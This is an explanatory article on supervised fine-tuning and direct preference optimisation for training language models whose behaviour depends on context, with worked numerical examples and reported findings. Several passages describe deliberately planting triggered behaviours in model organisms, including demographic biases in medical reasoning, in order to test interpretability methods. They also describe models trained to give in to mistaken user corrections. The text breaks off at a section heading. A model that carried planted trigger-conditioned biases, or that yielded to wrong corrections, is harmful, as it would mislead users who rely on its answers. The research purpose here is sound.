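# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for teaching language models context-dependent behaviour

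## What does it mean for a trained behaviour to depend on context?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may hold instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and a question, it produces a completion. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it behaves in particular ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one method for this later stage, raises the probability of completions that someone has written or picked as good answers. Preference optimisation, another method, uses comparisons in which one completion counts as better than another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version that trains the model on these comparisons without first building a separate model to score answers.

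Developers want many behaviours only under certain conditions. An assistant should rely on a document only if the document is reliable, and give up an answer only if an objection to it is correct. A model can learn the behaviour without the condition, so that it also relies on unreliable documents or gives in to mistaken objections. A test will not detect this if it includes only cases where the condition holds.

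### Prompts, completions and probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over completions that depends on the prompt.

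For long completions the products become minute, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose that a model, asked when a museum closes, gives the three tokens of "At 8 pm" the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5:

- probability: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27
- log-probability: −0.11 − 0.51 − 0.69 = −1.31

A log-probability is at most zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely completion. If the prompt changes, the probability of the same three words may drop to 0.03, a log-probability of about −3.51. A behaviour depends on context when such probabilities change with the relevant feature of the prompt and stay roughly the same when something irrelevant changes.

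### Context, trigger and leakage

Context is anything in the prompt that should determine how the model behaves, such as a document, a system message (the developer's standing instructions), an image, or a fact about the user. The trigger is the feature of the context that should switch the trained behaviour on. A counterfactual prompt is a triggered prompt with only the trigger removed or replaced. Leakage occurs when the model shows the trained behaviour without the trigger.

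In the museum example, the prompt contains the sentence "On Fridays the museum closes at 8 pm" and asks when the museum closes on Friday. The sentence comes from the museum's website in the triggered version and from an anonymous forum comment in the counterfactual version. The behaviour is answering "At 8 pm", and it leaks if the model gives that answer based on the comment.

This problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches for documents and places them in the prompt. According to *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), a robust system must use reliable evidence, resist misleading text, and keep the correct answers it already had when retrieval is unreliable. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) built a test of these abilities from 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, with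 a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. They needed all four because a model that ignores every hint would look robust if the test contained only misleading hints.

In one of their comparisons, they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with DPO on misleading prompts only. Its accuracy under misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy under correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. With no hint, the trained model scored 70.9%. A model that had learned to ignore hints would have stayed near that figure under either kind of hint, so this one seems to have learned to move away from whatever answer a hint proposed. The size of the harm varies considerably by model. On Qwen3-4B, the same kind of training lowered accuracy under correct hints by only 2.7 points.

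Corrections raise the same difficulty in conversation. The model should change its answer when the correction is right, which is the trigger, and leakage means abandoning a good answer because somebody objected. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gives one dialogue with a wrong correction and one with a right correction. In the first, the model has correctly said that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and its partner insists on 1998. In the second, the model says that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and its partner rightly names Martin Peters. The partners sound equally sure, and no word in the prompt marks the trigger, so the model has to compare the partner's claim with what it learned in earlier training.

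A trained model may respond to a stand-in for the intended trigger. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a balance of good and bad corrections and asked what predicted whether it would change its answer. The probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the rival one predicted this with 95.9% accuracy. Once these were accounted for, the rival answer's correctness was not a significant predictor. The model had learned something like "change when the other answer is more plausible", which works well only to the extent that plausible answers are also correct.

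The third case has an easier trigger and a less serious behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to favour Italian dishes whenever the conversation concerns food, which is the trigger. The preference should appear when a user asks what to cook for friends on Saturday, but not when the user asks what to plan for them. Suggesting risotto in answer to the second question would be leakage, even if it were a good suggestion.

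The model that favours Italian food is a model organism: a model that researchers deliberately train to show a known behaviour so that they can study it. Unlike reliable use of documents or sensible handling of corrections, its behaviour doesn't make a better product. Its main use is in testing interpretability methods, which try to find out what a model has learned by inspecting its internal activity. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can check whether a method finds it. Other model organisms have behaviours closer to real worries. For example, *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) installs demographic biases in medical reasoning. Conditionality matters for these models too, since a bias that appears with every patient is a different object of study from one that appears only with some.

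### Two rates, and a starting point

Wang and colleagues measure a trained behaviour with two quantities. The target-behaviour rate, r, is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and the counterfactual rate, r_c, is the share of counterfactual prompts on which it does so. They treat a high r as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that produces the target output on every prompt also has a high r.

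Suppose two models each answer 100 museum questions twice, once with the website as the source and once with the forum comment.

| | r | r_c | Correct behaviour over all 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 52.5% |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 82.5% |

Judged by r alone, A is the better model. But replacing the website with the forum comment lowers A's rate of answering "At 8 pm" by only 5 points, compared with 65 for B. B is fourteen times as likely to give that answer when the source is the website as when it is the comment, whereas A is almost equally likely to give it with either source. B has therefore learned the condition far better, though it has learned the behaviour less thoroughly. It fails to use a good source in 30 cases out of 100, which a developer might reasonably mind. Still, A is close to a model that repeats whatever it reads, which would score exactly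 50%.

Real training runs produce models like A or its opposite. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only to resist wrong corrections. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong corrections, the rate at which it kept its right answers rose from 25.3% to 64.7%. That figure alone would suggest the training had succeeded, but the model's rate of accepting right corrections fell from 65.6% to 22.4%. The same one-sided training cut the much larger Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance of right corrections from 61.5% to 13.7%. When Llama-3.1-70B was trained on both kinds of correction, it kept 80.4% of its right answers and accepted 68.7% of right corrections.

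How strict a test r_c provides depends on the prompts used to measure it. Szablewski and colleagues checked for leakage on 1,000 general prompts rather than matched counterfactuals, after screening out those within the trigger's subject. Across the trained models in their main results, the behaviours appeared on 0.14% of such prompts on average. This is good evidence that the behaviours do not turn up everywhere, but weaker evidence about where their boundaries lie, because a general prompt gives a model little reason to mention Italian food, unlike the question about planning Saturday for friends.

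Both rates also need to be compared with the same model's rates before training. In another experiment, Szablewski and colleagues trained models to mention submarines in military contexts. One of these models did so on 80.5% of military prompts, but the untrained model already did so on 20.7%, because submarines are a natural thing to mention there. The model trained by the same general method to show the Italian-food behaviour did so only 11.5% of the time, but the untrained model's rate was 3.0%, so training nearly quadrupled the rate in both cases. Model A's rates of 0.90 and 0.85 also depend on this comparison. If the untrained model had scored 0.88 and 0.84, training did almost nothing, whereas if it had scored 0.10 and 0.08, training installed a strong behaviour with hardly any condition attached.

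The right target for r_c is sometimes above zero. In the medical questions of Wang and colleagues, one planted bias is a preference for aggressive treatment when the patient is young. The untrained model chose aggressive treatment in 29.6% of the triggered cases and 22.8% of the counterfactual ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that this treatment is correct in about a quarter of the counterfactual cases, so a model that never chose it for older patients would make a new error. They accept an r_c of up to 0.30 for this bias. They accept at most 0.05 for a planted bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, where the untrained model's r_c was only 0.024.

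### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The data for SFT consist of demonstrations, each made up of a prompt and a target completion. The data for preference optimisation consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. For the museum question they look like this:

| Prompt | Target in a demonstration | Chosen in a pair | Rejected in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
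| *Triggered.* From the museum's website: "On Fridays the museum closes at 8 pm." When does the museum close on Friday? | At 8 pm. | At 8 pm. | I can't confirm that. |
| *Counterfactual.* From an anonymous forum comment: "On Fridays the museum closes at 8 pm." When does the museum close on Friday? | I can't confirm that. | I can't confirm that. | At 8 pm. |

A preference pair contains everything a demonstration does, plus a rejected completion. Szablewski and colleagues made their demonstrations from pairs by joining each prompt to the chosen completion and leaving out the rejected one. SFT then raises the probability of the chosen completion, while DPO raises it relative to that of the rejected one.

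The two rows use the same two completions with their roles reversed, so only the source of the sentence distinguishes them. A model that learns to favour "At 8 pm" regardless of the source will get the first row right and the second wrong. Wang and colleagues structure their medical data in the same way. The biased option is the target, or the chosen completion, on triggered questions, and the original answer replaces it on counterfactual questions. They used 1,500 triggered and 500 counterfactual examples for each bias.

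Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The base model is the model before the training being compared, even if its developers have already tuned it to follow instructions. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on to them, which takes fewer computing resources. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for two to five epochs, with three seeds per setting, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted all the weights for one epoch.

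The choice of random seed can have a surprisingly large effect on results. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B only to resist corrections, it kept its right answers 50.7% of the time on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. The untrained model kept them 54.5% of the time, so a single run could have shown a clear gain or a clear loss.

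## What does each objective reward?

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the loss, a number calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the completions in the data. Each adjustment uses the gradient of the loss, which shows in which direction and how strongly a small change to each weight would move the loss. SFT and DPO can produce different models from the same prompts and chosen completions because their losses differ. SFT's loss depends on how probable the target completion is, while DPO's depends on how much more the model favours the chosen completion over the rejected one than a reference model does. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the base model.

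### The supervised loss

For a prompt x and a target completion with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the target, summed over its tokens:

L_SFT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The museum answer "At 8 pm" has a log-probability of −1.31, so its loss is 1.31. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every target token a probability of 1. Developers often leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, which is called prompt masking.

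To produce the probabilities at one position, the model computes a score for every token it could write next, and then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The step that lowers the loss fastest changes the score of each token k in proportion to

1[k is the target] − pₖ

where the first term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Suppose that after "At" the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "20" (the start of "20:00") 0.3, "6" 0.05, and all remaining tokens 0.05 between them. The score of "8" then rises by 0.4 units, while "20" falls by 0.3, "6" by 0.05 and the rest by 0.05 in total.

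"20" begins a correct answer in another format, whereas "6" would make a visitor think that the museum closes two hours early. SFT nevertheless pushes "20" down six times as hard, because it was six times as probable. The loss lowers every alternative in proportion to its current probability and contains no information about which alternative is the serious mistake. (Real updates are messier than this, because all the scores depend on the same weights, and a step that helps in one place disturbs others.)

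In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on the chosen completions from preference datasets. They then measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen completion at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy hardly rose, which they found unsurprising because such training contains no information about how the two completions compare.

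### From comparisons to a reward

Turning a preference pair into a loss takes some assumption about how preferences arise, and most work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each completion y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward R(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring one completion depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

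P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y⁺ is the chosen completion and y⁻ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that y⁺ is preferred, a difference of 1 in its favour gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every completion to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that this preference model is a convenient approximation and does not imply that human values reduce to one number.

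Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs, choosing its weights to minimise −log σ(reward difference). They then let the language model write completions, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximise

average R(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] over completions generated by the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model gives more probability to completions that are unlikely under the reference model. Without the penalty, the trained model could drift towards strange completions that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The coefficient beta (β)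 sets the strength of the penalty.

### Taking the reward model out

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts by asking which model would maximise the RLHF objective if it could give any probability to any completion. For a single prompt, the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero under that constraint gives, for every completion,

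R(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] = a constant that depends only on x

Solving for the probability gives the best model, p*:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) over all possible completions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best model is the reference model with probability shifted towards completions with a high reward. Suppose there are only two possible completions, "At 8 pm" and "I can't confirm that". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward of "At 8 pm" is higher by 1. The best model then gives "At 8 pm" a probability of 0.22 with a beta of 10, 0.40 with a beta of 1, and 0.9998 with a beta of 0.1.

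The next step reads the same equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log[p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every model is therefore the best model for some reward, and the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's determines that reward up to the term β log Z(x). The quantity β log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] is the model's implicit reward. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. But both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

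Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of p*, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β × m)

m = log[p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The margin, m, is the chosen completion's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected completion's gain. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, and developers can compute the reference model's two in advance because that model never changes. Rafailov and colleagues use a model already trained with SFT as the reference. If none is available, they first train one on the chosen completions. Their default beta is 0.1.

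The optimum of this loss also depends on how researchers pair the completions. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), minimising the loss reweights the reference model by the ratio of how often a completion appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. A completion that appears equally often in both roles for the same prompt therefore gets no extra weight for being a good answer.

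### What one update does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−β × m) × [∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x)]

Because training moves against the gradient, the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−β × m), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair affects the update. It starts at 0.5, rises if the rejected completion gains probability relative to the chosen one, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

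Take the triggered museum pair, with a reference model that gives "At 8 pm" a probability of 0.03 and "I can't confirm that" a probability of 0.40. Training raises the first to about 0.22 and lowers the second to about 0.02. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, these are a gain of 2 nats and a loss of 3. With a beta of 0.1, the numbers are:

| | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
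| Margin | 0 | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| Margin times beta | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.378 |

When DPO training starts from the reference model, every pair begins at a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, however well or badly the model already handles it. The loss also doesn't depend on how the margin between the two completions arose. A margin of 5 could mean that the chosen completion's log-probability fell by 1 nat while the rejected one's fell by 6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss permits such cases, which are called likelihood displacement.

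Beta weights the penalty for moving away from the reference in the RLHF objective and multiplies the margin in the DPO loss. These roles are consistent, since a higher beta tends to keep the model closer to the reference in both. In DPO, the gradient weight falls to 0.1 once the margin reaches about 22 nats with a beta of 0.1, but at only about 2.2 nats with a beta of 1. However, beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so a high beta makes the first updates larger. DPO also never measures the KL divergence on text that the model writes. It constrains the model only through the completions in the dataset, so the model's behaviour elsewhere is less controlled than the word "penalty" implies.

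### Change relative to the reference

A model prefers the chosen completion when it gives it the higher probability. The size of this preference is the absolute gap, G = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x), and the reference model has a gap of its own, G_ref. Rearranging the four terms of the margin gives

m = G − G_ref

DPO therefore rewards a change in the model's preference, not the preference itself. For example, the reference model might favour the rejected completion by 5 nats, making it about 148 times as probable as the chosen one. If training reduces that gap to 2 nats, or about 7 to 1, the margin is 3. With a beta of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though the model still favours the rejected completion. The loss would be exactly the same for a pair on which the reference model favoured the chosen completion by 5 nats and the trained model favours it by 8.

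The loss a model must reach to rank a pair correctly therefore depends on the reference gap. For the pair with a reference gap of −5, the model prefers the chosen completion only when the loss is below 0.474. If the gap were −20, the loss would have to fall below 0.127. Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in a reference model can be nearly impossible for DPO to correct, and they found that DPO rarely reversed a ranking in practice. Two public models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, whereas perfect optimisation would have given about 99% for a typical beta. Part of the shortfall comes from length, because chosen completions are often longer and every extra token lowers a completion's probability. After correcting for length, the two models scored 54% and 53%, which is still close to chance.

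In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term premature satisfaction for the problem that the gradient weight shrinks while the model is still wrong. In their example, the reference gap is −3, the model's gap is −1, and beta is 1. The model still favours the rejected completion, but the weight has already fallen to 0.119.

How much this matters depends on beta and on the length of the completions. With a beta of 0.1, the weight in the same example would be 0.45, barely below its starting value. But reference gaps can be far larger than 3 nats, since a completion of several hundred tokens adds up several hundred log-probabilities. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 46.69 nats for the gaps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a common preference dataset. At a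 beta of 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −47 has a loss and a gradient weight of about 0.009 each when the model becomes indifferent, so a developer watching the loss would think that the model had learned the pair long before then.

### Behaviours that start out rare

Researchers often want to install a behaviour that the base model seldom shows, so completions with that behaviour start with a large negative gap. To compare the losses in this case, suppose two questions each have only two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The base model shows it 0.1% of the time on the first question and 50% of the time on the second. Training raises both gaps by 4 nats, and beta is 0.1.

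| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.1% | 50% |
| Probability after training | 5.2% | 98.2% |
| SFT loss after training | 2.96 | 0.018 |
| SFT's remaining push (1 − p) | 0.95 | 0.018 |
| DPO loss after training | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| DPO's remaining weight | 0.40 | 0.40 |

SFT's loss differs sharply between the two cases, and its gradient stays almost at full strength where the target behaviour is still rare. DPO's loss is the same in both, so it doesn't show that the target behaviour occurs only about 5% of the time in one of them. DPO may still be able to teach rare behaviours. Its gradient weight here is 0.40, and for short answers like these, raising the log-odds by only 3 nats would bring the rare behaviour to about even odds. Long completions are a more serious obstacle because they start with gaps of tens of nats.

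The same property affects a behaviour's condition. Suppose the base model favours "At 8 pm" over "I can't confirm that" by 3 nats, whether the source is the museum's website or the anonymous comment, and that these are the only two answers. If DPO then moves both preferences 2 nats in the right direction, both pairs have a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.598. With the website as the source, the model now favours "At 8 pm" by 5 nats, and r rises from 95% to 99%. With the comment as the source, it still favours "At 8 pm" by 1 nat, so r_c is 73% and the behaviour still leaks in most counterfactual cases.

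For longer answers, the gap between two completions predicts behaviour less well, because the model will probably write neither of them. A model could rank the chosen recipe for risotto below the rejected recipe for tacos and still suggest some other Italian dish. Researchers therefore have to measure r and r_c on answers the model generates, whichever loss they use.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

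The derivation of DPO suggests that it reaches the same result as RLHF by a shorter route. Yang and colleagues argue that this is true only under a condition on the reference model. By the formula for the best model, RLHF's optimum has the gap

G* = G_ref + ΔR / β

where ΔR is the true difference in reward. Suppose again that the reference gap is −5 and beta is 0.1. If 73% of annotators prefer the chosen completion, ΔR is 1 and the optimal gap is +5. But if only 55% prefer it, ΔR is 0.2 and the optimal gap is −3, so RLHF's best model still favours the rejected completion. The benefit in reward is too small to justify moving further from the reference.

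Yang and colleagues prove that the RLHF and DPO objectives are equivalent only if G_ref is greater than −ΔR / β for every pair in the data. When a pair violates this condition, the optimal RLHF model gives the rejected completion a higher probability than the preferred one. The DPO loss has no finite minimum and keeps falling as the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected completions rises. As DPO training raises this gap, the model passes through what they call the undesirable solution space, where it has improved on the reference but still gives the rejected completion a higher probability. It may stay there because the gradient weight shrinks as the gap rises.

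An earlier theorem narrows the claim. Chen and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the data reflect the true proportion of annotators on each side, and their proof puts no condition on the reference model. If 55% of annotators prefer a completion, such data include the pair in both orders, in a ratio of 55 to 45. The DPO loss then has its minimum at a finite gap, the same −3 as in RLHF. The optimal gap becomes infinite only if the data contain the pair in a single order, even when the reference model already favours the chosen completion. So the condition of Yang and colleagues seems to identify the pairs that the shared optimum ranks wrongly, more than the pairs on which DPO and RLHF differ. Yang and colleagues note that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not their condition does.

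When researchers plant a behaviour, they write the pairs according to a rule, with no annotators to disagree, so every pair appears in only one order. The ideal gap is then infinite on every pair, triggered or counterfactual, and no run reaches it. The model's final behaviour depends on how far training gets, which depends on beta, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the starting gaps.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1. This estimate depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In their data, ΔR / β averages only 0.20 nats, so ΔR averages 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that annotators prefer the chosen completion 50.5% of the time. If 90% of annotators preferred it, ΔR / β would be about 22 nats, and the share of failures would drop below 30%, assuming that the reference gaps follow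 a bell curve. The finding that reference models often favour the rejected completion is more robust because it doesn't involve rewards. Yuan and colleagues found this in about 45% of pairs even when their reference model had already been through preference optimisation.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the absolute gap G, with a coefficient γ. The loss that they derive from it, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts an extra amount from the scaled margin:

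L = −log σ(β × m − γ × [1 / p_ref(y⁺ | x) + 1 / p_ref(y⁻ | x)])

For the museum pair, with reference probabilities of 0.03 and 0.40 and the paper's setting of γ = 0.25, the extra amount is about 9. The gradient weight then starts at 0.9999 instead of 0.5 and stays above one half until the margin reaches 90 nats. It no longer fades before the model ranks the pair correctly, but it also stays high long afterwards. For a long completion with a log-probability of −200, the formula as written gives an extra amount of around 10⁸⁶, so it presumably has to be rescaled in practice.

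On ordinary preference data, constrained preference optimisation was only slightly better than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, it won 26.6% of comparisons and DPO won 25.1%, after a correction for length. The difference became large when Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by first training it on rejected completions from part of the data. With 20% of the data used this way, constrained preference optimisation won 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. With 40%, they won 24.3% and 16.0% respectively. This result is the closest to the case of a rare behaviour, because the reference model starts out strongly biased towards the wrong completions. However, it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and measures general answer quality, not whether a behaviour follows its trigger.

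Yuan and colleagues propose a simpler change, which sets negative values of G_ref to zero and otherwise leaves DPO as it is. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. When Yang and colleagues tried the same clipping as a baseline, it won 23.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for their own method under the same judge. The two results are compatible, since the first compares clipping with DPO and the second compares it with a rival fix, but they leave it unclear how much clipping alone achieves. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises the answer built by taking the reference model's most probable token at each step, but only while the model in training still prefers the rejected completion to the chosen one.

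The equivalence has another limit, which adjusting the reference gap cannot remove. The derivation assumes that the model can give any probability to any completion, but a real model's completions share weights, so it can't set their probabilities independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy model that chooses among three actions and has only one adjustable number, so raising the probability of one action necessarily lowers that of another. DPO changed the three probabilities from equal to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which reversed the true order of preference and lowered the average reward. When the data contained equal numbers of each comparison, DPO raised the average reward instead. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers and is much less constrained, but it uses the same ones for every prompt, so the mix of pairs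 in the data can matter there too.

### Related methods

Several other methods change one part of this design. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single completions labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs, and it weights gains relative to the reference differently from losses. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has no reference model and adds a penalty to the SFT loss based on the odds of the chosen completion against the rejected one. SimPO also drops the reference. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two completions and requires the chosen one's to be higher by a set amount, so improvement alone does not produce a low loss if the model still prefers the rejected completion. Yuan and colleagues point out that SimPO therefore lacks the reference that keeps DPO stable.

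On-policy reinforcement learning differs more fundamentally, because it trains the model on completions it has just written, scored by a reward model or an automatic check. SFT and the usual form of DPO are off-policy, because their completions come from elsewhere. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that off-policy training can expose a model to behaviour it does not yet reliably produce, while on-policy training corrects what it already does. If the base model shows a behaviour once in a thousand answers, on-policy training has to generate about a thousand answers to find one to reward, whereas a demonstration or preference pair supplies the example directly.

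## What happens to the rejected completion?

Training methods differ in how they treat the rejected completion in a preference pair. SFT on the chosen completions alone discards it. SFT on both completions makes it more likely, as if it were another good answer. Unlikelihood training pushes its probability, p⁻, down by adding a loss of −log(1 − p⁻). DPO pushes the rejected completion's log-probability down and the chosen one's up with equal strength. The table gives the strength of each method's push on the two log-probabilities, where m is again the margin.

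| Training | Push on the chosen completion | Push on the rejected completion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen | +1 | none |
| SFT on both | +1 | +1 |
| SFT on chosen, with unlikelihood | +1 | −p⁻ / (1 − p⁻) |
| DPO | +β × σ(−β × m) | −β × σ(−β × m) |

SFT on both completions would stop a dataset from teaching a condition. In the museum data, the model would train on "At 8 pm" and "I can't confirm that" equally often after either source. The loss is lowest when each answer has a probability of 50% whatever the source, so r and r_c would both be 50%.

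The unlikelihood push fades as the rejected completion becomes rare, from 0.67 when p⁻ is 0.4 to 0.004 when p⁻ is 0.004. DPO's push depends on the margin instead. If the rejected completion's log-probability falls by 10 nats while the chosen one's stays the same, the rejected completion becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but with a beta of 0.1 the push only falls from 0.05 to 0.027. DPO can therefore keep pushing on completions that the model would almost never write. On other pairs it doesn't push far enough. After Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with DPO, the chosen completion was more likely than the rejected one in only 55.9% of evaluation pairs.

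### SFT and DPO on the same dataset

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these treatments on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs of completions rated by language models. It then compared the resulting models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won, with and without the correction for length.

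| Training | Llama-3-8B, corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, corrected | Mistral-7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% | 2.39% | 1.24% |
| SFT on chosen | 0.27% | 1.74% | 2.86% | 2.61% |
| SFT on both | 0.19% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 1.86% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 5.14% | 4.72% |

DPO clearly did best on both models. SFT on the chosen completions improved Mistral slightly but made Llama much worse than it had been at the start. Pang and colleagues think the likely reason is that UltraFeedback was built for preference learning, so its chosen completions are poor targets for SFT. A chosen completion only has to be better than its partner, and both may be mediocre. When researchers teach a model a specific behaviour, they write or select chosen completions that show exactly the behaviour they want, so SFT should do better there than in this table.

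Another weakness of the comparison is that the training recipe varied along with the loss. Pang and colleagues ran the SFT themselves but used ready-made DPO models from SimPO's developers. The table is also weak evidence of how much harm imitating rejected completions does. On Llama, the raw scores of the two kinds of SFT amount to about 14 and 10 wins.

### What a pair teaches

A rejected completion names an error to avoid. In the earlier example, SFT on "At 8 pm" pushed "20" down six times as hard as "6", although "20" begins a correct answer. Suppose that the developers instead use DPO with "At 6 pm" as the rejected completion. The word "At" has the same probability in both completions and cancels out of the margin. At the next position, DPO subtracts one SFT update from another:

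(1[k is "8"] − pₖ) − (1[k is "6"] − pₖ) = 1[k is "8"] − 1[k is "6"]

The terms in pₖ cancel, so the score of "8" rises, the score of "6" falls by the same amount, and the score of "20" doesn't change.

This precision depends on how the two completions differ. In a minimal pair, they differ only in the behaviour that the context should control. If the rejected completion is instead "Thank you for your question! Unfortunately, I am unable to confirm the museum's closing time at present", the pair also teaches the model to be brief and to leave out thanks, because DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens and does not distinguish the ones that matter from those that don't.

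An incidental difference can also reduce the training signal from a pair. Suppose the rejected completion has 40 tokens of polite padding, and the model learns to make each one less likely by half a nat. That alone creates a margin of 20 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the pair's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12 before the model has learned anything about websites and forum comments.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* that it matters how the rejected answer differs from the chosen one. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on pairs drawn from 32 sampled answers to each question. When they sorted the answers by outcome, DPO lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.14 to 75.82. The average rose to 82.69 when they used a checklist written for each question, so that the rejected answer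 had to fail on something essential that the chosen one mostly got right. The checklist pairs were not minimal pairs, however. In a further test, pairs with the largest gap in checklist score did slightly better than pairs with the smallest acceptable gap, at 61.01 against 59.96.

Pang and colleagues likewise found that DPO did worse on pairs with a small gap in rating. But the rating gap doesn't measure how similar two completions are as text, so this finding isn't evidence against minimal pairs. Two completions with similar ratings can share hardly a word, and in UltraFeedback the pairs with smaller rating gaps tended, if anything, to be further apart in meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model. "At 8 pm" and "At 6 pm" are nearly identical, but a rater who knew the closing time would score them very differently.

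### How the chosen completion can lose probability

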